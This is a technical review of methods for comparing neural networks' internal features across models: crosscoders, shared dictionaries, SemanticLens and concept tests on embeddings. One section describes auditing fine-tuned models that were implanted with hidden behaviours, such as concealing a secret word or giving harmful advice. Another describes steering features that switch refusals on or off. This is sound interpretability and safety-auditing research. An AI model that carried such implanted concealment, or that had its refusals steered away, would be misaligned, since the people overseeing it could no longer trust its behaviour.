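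Applying the same calculation to different parts of the base activation shows which problem is responsible. If the feature appears in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features already represent it, which suggests decoupling.

The proposed remedy is BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their norms. Features can then keep a small base norm without a penalty. The limit also discourages decoupling, because two active features use up twice as much of it as one.

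The researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 features and about 100 active per token. The table combines counts from an earlier version of the study, *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), with a test of the features' effect on the model's output. The two studies use slightly different formulas for the norms. By their cutoffs, a feature is exclusive if its direction in one model is at most 20% as long as its direction in the other, and shared if the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one.

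| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Features exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Gap in output closed by the more exclusive half | 29% | 50% |
| Gap in output closed by the less exclusive half | 41% | 6% |

For the last two rows, the researchers took the 3,176 features in each crosscoder that leaned most towards the chat model and split them in half by norm. They added each half to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own output (in KL divergence, near the start of the response). With BatchTopK, the more exclusive half accounted for far more of the difference between the models, but with L1 the less exclusive half accounted for more, so the L1 norms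 are misleading. Latent scaling still picked out the important features in the L1 crosscoder, and these did nearly as well as the best ones from BatchTopK.

The BatchTopK features exclusive to the chat model include ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses. About 40% of the exclusive features are active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone closed about 52% of the gap, slightly more than the best half of the features did.

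Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder still can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or only made an existing one active on different texts. It also misses much of what fine-tuning changed. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it reconstructed.

### Reserving features for each model

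BatchTopK doesn't remove the opposite bias, towards shared features. Joint training favours them because a shared feature helps to reconstruct two activations, while an exclusive one helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) saw this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* when they compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89, so their decoder vectors for Qwen were still about an eighth as long as those for Llama.

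The dedicated-feature crosscoder divides its dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It encodes and reconstructs A's activations using only A's own features and the shared ones, and likewise for B. A feature in A's part therefore has a norm of exactly zero in B, and errors in reconstructing B can't influence it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one model. The dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also generally produced more false positives, either shared concepts in an exclusive part or features that matched no concept. They accept this trade-off because their purpose is safety auditing, where they consider a missed difference worse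 than a false alarm.

Researchers choose the size of each part of a dedicated-feature crosscoder, so it would have "exclusive" features even if the two models were identical. These features therefore need an independent check.

Previous studies had used crosscoders only to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different architectures, so they also had to handle different tokenizers. They aligned the texts by expanding windows of tokens and trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers.

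To test whether the shared features connected the two models, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user and found the shared features closest to it. They combined those features' Qwen directions into a new vector. Adding this vector to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way.

### Differences checked by steering

The researchers set aside 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features, compared two pairs of models, and tested the most promising features by steering.

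| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Strengthening it produces propaganda; weakening it produces more truthful answers about Tiananmen Square |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strengthening it produces claims of American superiority; weakening it has no clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Strengthening it leads to refusals even of a sandwich recipe; weakening it stops refusals |
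| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Similar to Qwen |

Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but they hadn't known about the copyright feature, which makes it the better example of discovery. Weakening the copyright feature didn't make GPT-OSS reliably reproduce copyrighted texts. The model mostly invented text instead, so the feature seems to control refusal rather than access to memorised material.

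The researchers also tested exclusivity without using the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's direction. Then they steered both models and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. All the features in the table received the highest exclusivity score. Dedicated features in general scored higher than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, many of which had the same effect in both models.

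This score can overstate exclusivity because a linear map trained on general text may translate rare concepts badly. A failed translation would look like a missing feature. Translating rare features that both models are known to share would be a useful control.

Even a correct score only measures how a model represents a concept, not whether the model can recognise it. Llama can presumably recognise Communist Party positions, and Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that it has no direction that works like Qwen's. Most of the exclusive features also showed no meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method to find candidates for further testing. The candidates also vary between training runs. Across three random starting points, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice.

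### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

The division into three groups of features can fail when neither model was derived from the other. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small five-layer transformers on the same code, scientific papers and stories. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which has several small MLPs in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them. The other was dense, with one MLP per layer that processes every token.

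A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though each feature's directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But these models were trained separately and have different axes, so a low cosine isn't evidence against a shared feature.

They then reserved some features to be shared and gave each the same direction in both models. With BatchTopK, this version explained about 87% of the variance. It found 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

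However, the norms didn't fall into three separate groups, so these counts depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose. Under those cutoffs, a feature can count as exclusive to the dense model even if its direction in the other model is 60% as long. Forcing shared features to have the same direction is also a poor fit for models with different axes, because it could put concepts that both models have into the exclusive groups.

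Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer but more specialised features. Its smaller feature count fits this conclusion, but one would expect specialised features to be active less often, and the features exclusive to this model were active more often than the shared ones. The dense model's exclusive features were active less often than the shared ones. The dictionary's size can also affect such differences in frequency. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a toy model in which a frequency gap between shared and exclusive features appeared with 1,024 features for 700 underlying factors, but disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors.

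### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic presents a different difficulty, because it may change a model's behaviour a lot but its activations very little. Suppose the base model's activation is (0.8, 0.6) and the fine-tuned model's is (0.8, 0.7). A crosscoder that reconstructs both as (0.8, 0.6) has a squared error of 0.01, less than half a percent of the two vectors' combined squared length. Training therefore puts little pressure on the crosscoder to use one of its active features for the difference.

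Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that covers only this difference:

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here a and b are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, W_base and W_ft are the two decoders, and z_Δ contains the strengths of the features that aren't reserved as shared. In the example, reconstructing both activations as (0.8, 0.6) would miss the whole difference of (0, 0.1). Shared features make up 20% of the dictionary and can't reduce this loss. To make the differences larger, the researchers also trained on each model's responses to the same general prompts, and passed every response through both models.

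The researchers tested the method on 10 models that others had fine-tuned to show a particular odd behaviour. Some made false claims, such as that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. Others gave harmful advice, hid a secret word, or had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, the researchers examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted the method as successful if at least one feature matched the behaviour both when used for steering and in the texts that activated it most.

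Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10 models. A crosscoder with reserved shared features but no difference loss succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one version). The result for the cat preference was weaker than the others. Steering had little effect on general prompts, and adding the feature to the base model made it talk about all kinds of animals.

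By default, the training data included the fine-tuning data when it was available. An auditor might not have that data, but Kassem and colleagues say leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

A method designed to find small differences might also find some that aren't real. The researchers report a false-positive rate of 0%, but in their comparison of methods this means only that Delta-Crosscoder never failed to find a relevant feature. A test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives better evidence. The relative decoder norms of all the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy, though, because the difference between identical models is exactly zero on every token. A harder test would compare the original with a copy fine-tuned on a small amount of additional general text, which would have many small differences but no new behaviour.

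## 2025 to 2026: one dictionary for several models

A standard crosscoder adds up the scores from both models before it computes a feature's strength, so it can't work properly on one model alone. This is inconvenient for comparing many models or reusing one set of labelled features on each of them. Four designs from 2025 and 2026 address this. They differ mainly in what they force the models to share, which can be the features' strengths, the choice of active features or the features' directions.

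### Universal SAEs: one model encodes, all decode

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model its own encoder and decoder but made every decoder work from the same list of strengths. For each batch of images, training picks one model i at random, encodes its vectors, and asks every model's decoder to rebuild that model's own vectors from the result:

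z = TopK(W_enc,i (x_i − b_i))

x̂_j = D_j z, for every model j

loss = Σ_j ‖x_j − x̂_j‖

Suppose feature 17 represents "bird" and has the direction (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B. If A's encoder gives the feature a strength of 0.8 for a photo, the decoders have to turn that 0.8 into (0.8, 0) for A and (0, 0.8) for B. In a later batch, B's encoder may be used instead, so it has to learn to give the feature about the same strength as A's encoder would. As a result, feature 17 comes to mean the same thing in both models.

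The researchers trained a universal SAE with 6,144 features on three vision models: DINOv2, trained on images alone; SigLIP, trained on images with captions; and ViT, trained to sort images into labelled classes. When the encoder and decoder belonged to the same model, the dictionary explained 77% of the variance for DINOv2, 61% for SigLIP and 59% for ViT. Separate SAEs for each model explained about 80%, 70% and 70%, respectively. When one model's encoder was paired with another's decoder, the universal SAE explained only 25–45%.

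To find out how widely the models share a feature, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often it was active in each model and computed

entropy = −Σ_i p_i log p_i / log M

where p_i is the proportion of the feature's activations that come from model i, and M is the number of models. The score is 1 if all three models activate the feature equally often and 0 if only one does. Two models that activate it equally often, with the third never doing so, give log 2 / log 3 = 0.63. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6.

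The researchers also checked how often all three models activated a feature on the same image patch, since models can activate a feature equally often but on different images. For the 100 features with the most energy, this happened in 50–80% of activations. For the top 1,000, the average was 31%. The features that all three models most often activated together also tended to have the most energy, which Thasarathan and colleagues take as a sign that the most important concepts are the most universal. But a feature that is active on many patches will have more energy and more joint activations, so frequency alone could produce this correlation.

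Only 23–38% of the universal features had a close counterpart (a cosine above 0.5) in a separately trained SAE for the same model. The researchers conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. However, the five dictionaries that Papadimitriou and colleagues trained for a single model also shared few features, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of the mismatch.

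### SPARC: the same active features in every model

Nothing in a universal SAE guarantees that two encoders will pick the same features for the same image. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, built in that guarantee. Each model s computes its own scores h_s, but the K features with the highest total become active in all the models:

I = TopK(Σ_s h_s)

z_s = ReLU(h_s) for the features in I, and 0 for the rest

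Each model has its own strength for each concept, so a reader can see when a concept is stronger in one model than in another. The loss includes a cross-reconstruction term, which trains each model's decoder to rebuild that model's vectors from the other models' concept strengths as well as its own.

SPARC learned its features from DINO and from CLIP's image and text encoders, using captioned photos. For each encoder, the paper takes the 50 images on which a feature is strongest and counts the labels of the objects in them. The agreement score is how much these counts overlap between encoders. SPARC scored 0.80 and a universal SAE scored 0.22. Without cross-reconstruction SPARC still scored 0.73, but when each encoder chose its own features the score fell to 0.26.

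Much of this agreement follows from SPARC's design. If SPARC selects a feature for only 60 images, and every encoder gives it a positive strength on all of them, each encoder's top 50 must come from those 60. Any two lists then share at least 40 images, even if the encoders rank them in unrelated ways.

A better test of the benefit is searching DINO's images with words, which a shared dictionary makes possible even though DINO has no text encoder. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the features of a class name, such as "cat", to locate the object in DINO's representation of a photo. The overlap with the object's true outline was 0.143 with joint feature selection and 0.129 with separate selection, compared with 0.157 for CLIP's own image and text encoders. Joint selection helped, but much less than one would expect from the difference between 0.80 and 0.26.

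The universal SAE was also a weak baseline in this study. It explained 11% of DINO's variance, while Thasarathan and colleagues reported 77% for DINOv2 with their own version.

### SharedSAE: a vote, or one model alone

SPARC needs input from all the models to choose features, even if the reader is interested in only one model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) set out to train a dictionary on several language models together that would work with any one of them. They used four models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

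Typical vector lengths in these models differ by up to a factor of about 1,000. If the dictionary simply added the scores, the model with the largest vectors would decide nearly everything. SharedSAE therefore divides each model's list of scores a_m, its code, by the code's length before adding them:

I = TopK(Σ_m a_m / ‖a_m‖)

The researchers call this a vote. In the following example, two models vote on three features with K = 1.

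| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's code | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Model B's code | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Raw sum | **100** | 91 | 2 |
| A's code divided by its length (134.5) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B's code divided by its length (2.24) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Sum after division | 0.74 | **1.12** | 0.89 |

Feature 1 has the highest raw sum but scores zero in model B, so selecting it gives B's decoder only a zero. After division, feature 2 has the highest sum and is selected instead. The division affects only the selection, and the decoders still receive the original strengths of 90 and 1.

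In an early experiment, Gemma had 93% of the raw vote, and the division gave each model about 25%. Average reconstruction rose only from 91.9% to 93.0% of the level that separate SAEs reached. According to Ognev and colleagues, SPARC deals with scale by normalizing every input vector to length 1, which discards its magnitude.

In half of the training steps, the encoder of one randomly chosen model u selects the features for all four models, so I = TopK(a_u). This prepares each encoder to work alone. In the early experiments, when Gemma's encoder selected the features alone, the variance explained for Gemma was about 16% without this training and 73% with it.

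The main part of the loss is

average over m of error(x_m, x̂_m) + average over m ≠ n of error(x_n, x̂_m→n)

where x̂_m→n is the reconstruction of model n's vector from model m's strengths, after rescaling them to model n's magnitude. An additional term revives inactive features.

### Aligning different tokenizers

All of this requires vectors from different models for the same piece of text, but the models split text differently. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". Ognev and colleagues extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure from two models to any number. It goes through a text with all the tokenizers at once:

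1. Take the next token from each model and compare the texts, ignoring capitals and differences in spacing.
2. If they differ, add the next token to whichever model's stretch of text is shortest.
3. Repeat until all the stretches contain the same text.
4. Keep each model's vector for the last token of its stretch.

For "1989", the procedure pairs one model's vector for "1989" with the other's vector for the final "9". Attention can bring information about "198" into the second vector, so both vectors can represent the whole number. About 93% of the matches needed only one token from each model. The procedure failed in nine of about 11,500 passages, mostly on scripts such as Khmer and on very long numbers.

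### Four language models of about 1B parameters

Ognev and colleagues trained every method on about 3.9 million aligned positions, with 32,768 features and 128 active at a time. The vectors came from a layer about 85% of the way through each model. Except where noted in the table, each method selected the active features separately for each model.

| | Separate SAEs | SharedSAE | Universal SAE | SPARC |
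|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, average | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.613 |
| Variance explained, Gemma | 0.868 | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.251 |
| Variance explained, joint choice | – | 0.799 | – | 0.732 |
| Prediction quality preserved | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.925 | 0.770 |

The last row shows how well the model predicted the next token when a layer's vectors were replaced with their reconstructions. A score of 1 means the predictions were as good as with the original vectors, and 0 means they were no better than with the average vector.

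SharedSAE performs almost as well as four separate dictionaries, and three training runs from different random starting points differed by at most 0.003 in variance explained. SPARC's average is low mostly because of Gemma. For the other three models, it explained about 73% of the variance, still less than SharedSAE's 80%. SPARC was also never trained for this use, because it always selects concepts for all its models jointly.

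SharedSAE can also translate between models. Feature strengths from one model, passed through another model's decoder, explained about 75% of the second model's variance. However, a plain linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, which uses no features, explained 61%, compared with 73% for a SharedSAE trained for a shorter time. The SharedSAE figures also benefit from the rescaling, which uses the magnitude of the target model's scores. Much of what carries over between the models therefore doesn't depend on the dictionary, whose main advantage is that people can read its features.

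### Why agreement under a joint choice is partly built in

Ognev and colleagues correlated each feature's strength in one model with its strength in another across the same tokens, including tokens where the feature was inactive. The table shows the median correlation over features.

| | Joint choice | Each model chooses alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.00 |
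| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 |

We can learn little about the models from the joint column. Suppose a joint vote activates a feature on 1% of tokens, and its strengths on those tokens are unrelated in two models, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in each. The correlation over all tokens is still about 0.92, because the vote makes both strengths zero on the same 99% of tokens.

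SPARC's median correlation of 0.00 understates how much the models agree. When each model chooses its features alone, Gemma uses only about 7,700 and OLMo about 31,000. Gemma's features agree well with the other models', with median correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs of models use many more features, most of them rarely active, and these pull the median to zero. With SPARC, all four models still share 49 of their 128 features for a typical token, compared with 59 with SharedSAE and about 3 by chance.

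SharedSAE's 0.79 is good evidence that its encoders agree without the joint vote. It is slightly higher than the 0.77 measured between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different random starting points. The figure was 0.72 on Wikipedia, which was not in the dictionary's training data. But SharedSAE's training rewards this agreement, both when one model selects the features for the others and when one model's strengths have to reconstruct another's vectors. The result therefore shows that these four models can share a set of features, not that they would produce the same features by themselves.

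The decoder directions give weaker support. Ognev and colleagues compared them between models using SVCCA, one of the scores from Lan and colleagues' study. The score was 0.34, versus 0.17 after they shuffled the features.

### Whether labels and functions carry over

Sharing one dictionary across several models saves labelling work if each label is correct for all of them. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 features. For each feature, a language model wrote one label based on the texts where the joint vote for that feature was strongest. An automatic evaluation then scored the label separately in each model.

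Only 10.6% of label-model pairs reached a clarity score of 0.9, the researchers' threshold for a clear label. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4.1–10.2%, so sharing a dictionary doesn't seem to explain the low percentage. Most features therefore lacked a reliable label.

For 17.2% of features, the label was clear in at least one model. These labels had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models, so they carried over fairly well. But the result is based on only about 17 features, and the average includes the models in which the label had already counted as clear.

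In another test, the researchers labeled each of 90 features four times, once from each model's own texts, and didn't compare the labels until the end. For 88 features, all four labels named the same concept. The researchers had picked most of these features partly because their strengths correlated well across the models, so the result applies to the best shared features rather than typical ones.

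Features that respond to the same texts may still do different things in different models. Ognev and colleagues gave each feature one score for its role in recognising input and another for its effect on output, then correlated these scores between models. The correlations averaged 0.52 for input and 0.48 for output, which they describe as partial agreement.

Steering gave similar results. The researchers added 12 features to each model's vectors at a strength that occurs naturally. On average, a feature's concept appeared in 16–22% more of the generated texts, compared with at most 4% for random features. At twice that strength, a feature for geological layers worked in all four models, but features for month names worked in none, so a feature that detects a word doesn't necessarily make the model write it.

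### Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary

A labelled dictionary would be more useful if it also worked for models released later. To add a new model, Ognev and colleagues train an encoder and decoder for it and leave the original ones unchanged. Half the time, the original models' vote determines which features are active for each token, and the other half, the new model alone determines them. Feature 8319, which responds to the word "free", should then respond to "free" in the new model too, so it doesn't need a new label.

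The researchers first left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and then attached the missing one. When concepts were selected using only the attached model, variance explained was 0.77 to 0.81, about 98% of the level for separate SAEs with similar training and about 95% of the level for fully trained ones. Each attachment took less than an hour on one graphics card.

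They also attached Qwen3.5-2B to the shared dictionary. Three quarters of its layers use a different kind of attention. It reached 0.78, but only 0.35 without training in choosing alone. An instruction-tuned Llama and another company's Hunyuan-1.8B did as well with the shared dictionary as with their own SAEs.

These results show that the new models' vectors contain the information needed to compute the old features, but not that the new models organise their content in the same way, because each new encoder is trained to match the original models' feature selections. The encoder is similar to a set of 32,768 probes that use the original features as labels. Some of these features, such as the one for "free", may be easy to find in any model that represents the current token. Attaching a model with random weights would show how much of the success comes from such features.

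Like any fixed list of concepts, a frozen dictionary also misses whatever only the new model encodes.

### GB-SAE: shared directions and private ones

Universal SAEs, SPARC and SharedSAE all give each model its own direction for every feature. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted models to share the directions as well. Their motivation is the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained on rich data converge on similar representations of the world. Their method, GB-SAE, combines one shared dictionary with a private dictionary for each model:

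x_i ≈ D_shared (g ⊙ z_i) + D_private,i ((1 − g) ⊙ z_i)

Here x_i is model i's vector after a fixed random projection to 768 coordinates, z_i lists the feature strengths from an encoder that all the models share, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate g holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. If a feature has a strength of 0.5 and a gate of 0.9, the shared dictionary receives 0.45 and the private one 0.05. Training pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, rewards accurate reconstruction by the shared dictionary alone, and penalises differences between the models' shared strengths.

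On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared dictionary alone explained 0.54 of the variance, the private dictionaries alone explained 0.11, and the two parts together explained 0.60. A separate SAE for each model explained 0.71.

Zhu and Luo compare GB-SAE's 0.54 with 0.20 for universal SAEs and 0.41 for SPARC, but those two scores are for a harder task, reconstructing one model's vector from strengths computed from another model's vector. GB-SAE computed the strengths from the same vector it then reconstructed.

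The three models probably also use the shared dictionary in different ways. If they all had the same strengths for an image, the dictionary would return the same vector for each of them. The random projections give the models unrelated axes, so the best single approximation of their three vectors is the average, which explains only about a third of the variance. The dictionary explained 0.54, which is more than identical strengths would allow.

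A search test supports the same conclusion. With four models and about 5,000 images, Zhu and Luo used one model's shared reconstruction of an image to find the same image among another model's reconstructions. The right image came first about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.02% by chance. The dictionary therefore aligns the models to some extent, but the search would have been almost perfect if the reconstructions had been identical.

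They also applied the dictionary to CLIP, which they had not used to train it. They kept the encoder, gate and shared dictionary fixed, replaced the random projection with a trained linear adapter, and trained a new private dictionary for CLIP. The shared dictionary explained 0.48 or 0.50, depending on a training setting, and the shared and private dictionaries together explained 0.83.

Encouragingly, the shared part did nearly as well for CLIP as for the original models. But the adapter could rotate CLIP's vectors to suit the dictionary. If the score was computed on the adapted vectors, the adapter could also raise it by discarding whatever the dictionary couldn't reconstruct. The private dictionary contributed about a third of the variance for CLIP, compared with 6% for the original models. Fitting the same adapter to a dictionary of random directions, as in Benson and colleagues' baseline,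 would show how much the learned directions matter.

### What a private feature proves

GB-SAE uses the same gate for all the models, so a feature that is private in one model is private in all of them, and it can be a concept that every model has. Suppose "bird" lies along (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B, and it activates on the same photos in both. GB-SAE may make this feature private because no single direction suits both models, while in a crosscoder it would count as shared. A private feature in GB-SAE therefore shows that the models represent the feature along different directions, which is usual for models trained separately.

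GB-SAE leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, nearly seven times as much as its private dictionaries add. So even if a feature is active only in model A, model B may still encode the concept in the variation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The split also depends on how strongly training pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, and Zhu and Luo say they have no principled way to choose this setting.

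Using a universal SAE, Thasarathan and colleagues found features active only in DINOv2, including some for lines that converge towards a vanishing point and for scenes viewed from the left or the right. Such features are plausible because DINOv2 is trained by comparing different views of the same image. But the dictionary left about 40% of SigLIP's and ViT's variation unexplained, so those models may encode perspective too.

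Many features that seem specific to one model no longer appear so when more tokens are examined. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues classified 1,397 SharedSAE features as specific to one model. With 100,000 tokens, they classified only 305 of these as specific and 497 as shared, while the rest were too rare to classify.

They then examined 66 features that looked specific to one model and had little or no measurable correlation with the others. This time they looked at the encoders' raw scores, without applying TopK. In 41 cases the other models responded to the same texts, and only 24 features responded in one model alone. These 24 are only candidates, because the other models could represent the same concepts through different features or in the unexplained part. Training a probe on labelled examples of the concept in each model would be a more direct test.

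### SemanticLens: comparing components in a third model

Instead of training a common dictionary, one can compare models by the images that activate their parts. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, do this with a third model, such as CLIP, which they call a "semantic expert". A component can be a single neuron or a feature from an SAE. The method has three steps:

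1. Find the images that activate the component most strongly. About 30 were enough in their tests on ImageNet.
2. Crop each image to the part that matters for the component.
3. Embed the crops with CLIP and average the vectors.

The result for component k is

v_k = average of F(x) over its example images x

where F is CLIP's image encoder. Since CLIP also embeds text, a user can search for "dog" and find the components whose vectors lie closest to it. To compare model M with model N, Dreyer and colleagues find the most similar component in N for each component in M and average the cosines:

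S(M→N) = average over k in M of the highest cos(v_k, v_j) for any j in N

The score depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose M has components for dogs and cats, N has the same two plus one for cars, and the three concepts are at right angles in CLIP. Then S(M→N) is 1, because N has both of M's components, but S(N→M) is 0.67.

SemanticLens can compare models that were never trained together, and adding a new one requires no retraining. However, it can only distinguish concepts that CLIP distinguishes. For example, DINOv2 has separate features for scenes viewed from the left and from the right. If CLIP gives nearly the same vector to both kinds of scene, the two features look identical in SemanticLens. A model with only one of them would then appear to have both, and the comparison would miss a difference that Thasarathan and colleagues' method can find.

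CLIP can also make the same feature look different in two models. If both models have the same feature for curves, but one model's top examples happen to show wheels and the other's show bowls, CLIP may place the features far apart because it is sensitive to the objects. Averaging causes a related problem for components with two meanings. If CLIP places dogs at (1, 0) and cars at (0, 1), a neuron that responds to both ends up near (0.5, 0.5), where it could match a component for something else.

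If CLIP is also one of the models being compared, its blind spots affect how the other model is judged. Repeating the comparison with an expert trained differently, such as DINOv2, would help identify the resulting errors. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it couldn't name the components, but a difference that appears with both experts is less likely to result from either one's blind spots.

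## 2026: testing labelled concepts across embedding models and layers

SemanticLens can miss a difference between two models if CLIP doesn't capture it, and a shared dictionary can miss a difference in whatever it fails to reconstruct. Researchers can avoid both problems by starting from a concept with known examples, such as sentences with and without "not", and running the same examples through every model. They then don't have to match features or guess their labels. But this tests only concepts somebody thought of, so a test of negation or emotion would not have revealed GPT-OSS's feature for copyright refusals.

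### Negation in sentence embeddings

"Giving orders" and "not giving orders" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, tested whether embeddings reflect this, using a method they call Concept Separation Curves:

1. Insert an article at a random place in a sentence ("a" or "the" in English, "de" or "het" in Dutch). This changes the wording but hardly the meaning.
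2. Insert "not" or "niet" at a random place in the original sentence.
3. Embed all the versions and compute the cosine between the original and each altered one.
4. Do this up to three times per sentence for each kind of change, and smooth the two sets of cosines into two curves, each with a total area of 1.

The score is the overlap of the curves:

overlap = Σ_s min(article curve at s, "not" curve at s), summed over all similarities s

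Suppose 80% of the sentences with an added article have a similarity above 0.9 and the other 20% have a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9. For sentences with an added "not", the shares are 10% and 90%. Adding the smaller share in each range gives an overlap of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The overlap ranges from 0, when the model separates the two changes completely, to 1, when their similarities are distributed identically.

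| Overlap | Dutch job skills | Dutch web, short | English web, short | English survey questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| TF-IDF | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| fastText, Dutch version | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| RobBERTa | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

GroNLP, a BERT model trained on Dutch, does best in Dutch but poorly in English. LaBSE, a multilingual model, does best in English. MPNet and RobBERTa barely separate the two changes in either language.

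TF-IDF only counts words and gives rare ones more weight, so its overlap of 0.30 on job skills must come from how often "niet" and the articles occur, not from what they mean. Word frequency could affect the other models' scores too. A useful control would be to insert a word, such as "also", that is about as common as "not" but doesn't reverse the meaning.

The overlap also doesn't show which change moved the vector further. With fastText, the sentences with "niet" stayed closer to the original than those with an added article, when they should have been further away. Keuren and colleagues acknowledge that a model could even score a perfect 0 with the curves in the wrong order, so one has to look at the curves as well.

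MPNet's curves have a second peak near −1, which means that one added word sometimes turned the vector almost completely around. Keuren and colleagues conclude that MPNet reacts to the positions of words more than to their content. But sentence-embedding models rarely give even unrelated sentences opposite vectors, so an error in computing the embeddings should be ruled out first. (The study also describes RobBERTa as an English model while citing a paper about a Dutch one.)

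Sentence length also affects overlap, because one word changes a long sentence less than a short one. Including longer sentences from the same Dutch websites raised GroNLP's overlap from 0.09 to 0.29. Models can therefore be compared only on the same sentences, and the comparison applies only to this one concept.

### Emotion in twelve text encoders

Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, tested a richer set of concepts on twelve embedding models. They left the models unchanged and trained separate predictors to estimate human ratings from the embeddings. The ratings came from three English datasets:

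- about 55,000 words and phrases rated for pleasantness, energy and sense of control
- almost 6,000 words rated for the intensity of eight emotions, such as joy and fear
- about 54,000 Reddit comments sorted into six emotions and a neutral class

If "pleasure" is in the training data and "pleasurable" in the test data, a predictor can succeed by copying the rating of the nearest word. To prevent this, the researchers grouped words with related meanings and kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data.

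The table shows results for six of the models on the first dataset. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that a predictor explains. The nearest-neighbour predictor estimates a word's rating from the ratings of the training words closest to it. The neural network can combine the coordinates in complicated ways.

| R² | Linear | Nearest neighbours | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM Embedding v2 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
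| OpenAI Text Embedding v3 Large | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA Embed Nemotron 8B | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Sentence T5 XXL | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

KaLM, an open model, came first with all three predictors, and Nomic came last. Open models that accept instructions did at least as well as the commercial ones on single words. On the Reddit comments, commercial models and models with preset prompts for particular tasks did best, so the ranking on single words doesn't hold for sentences.

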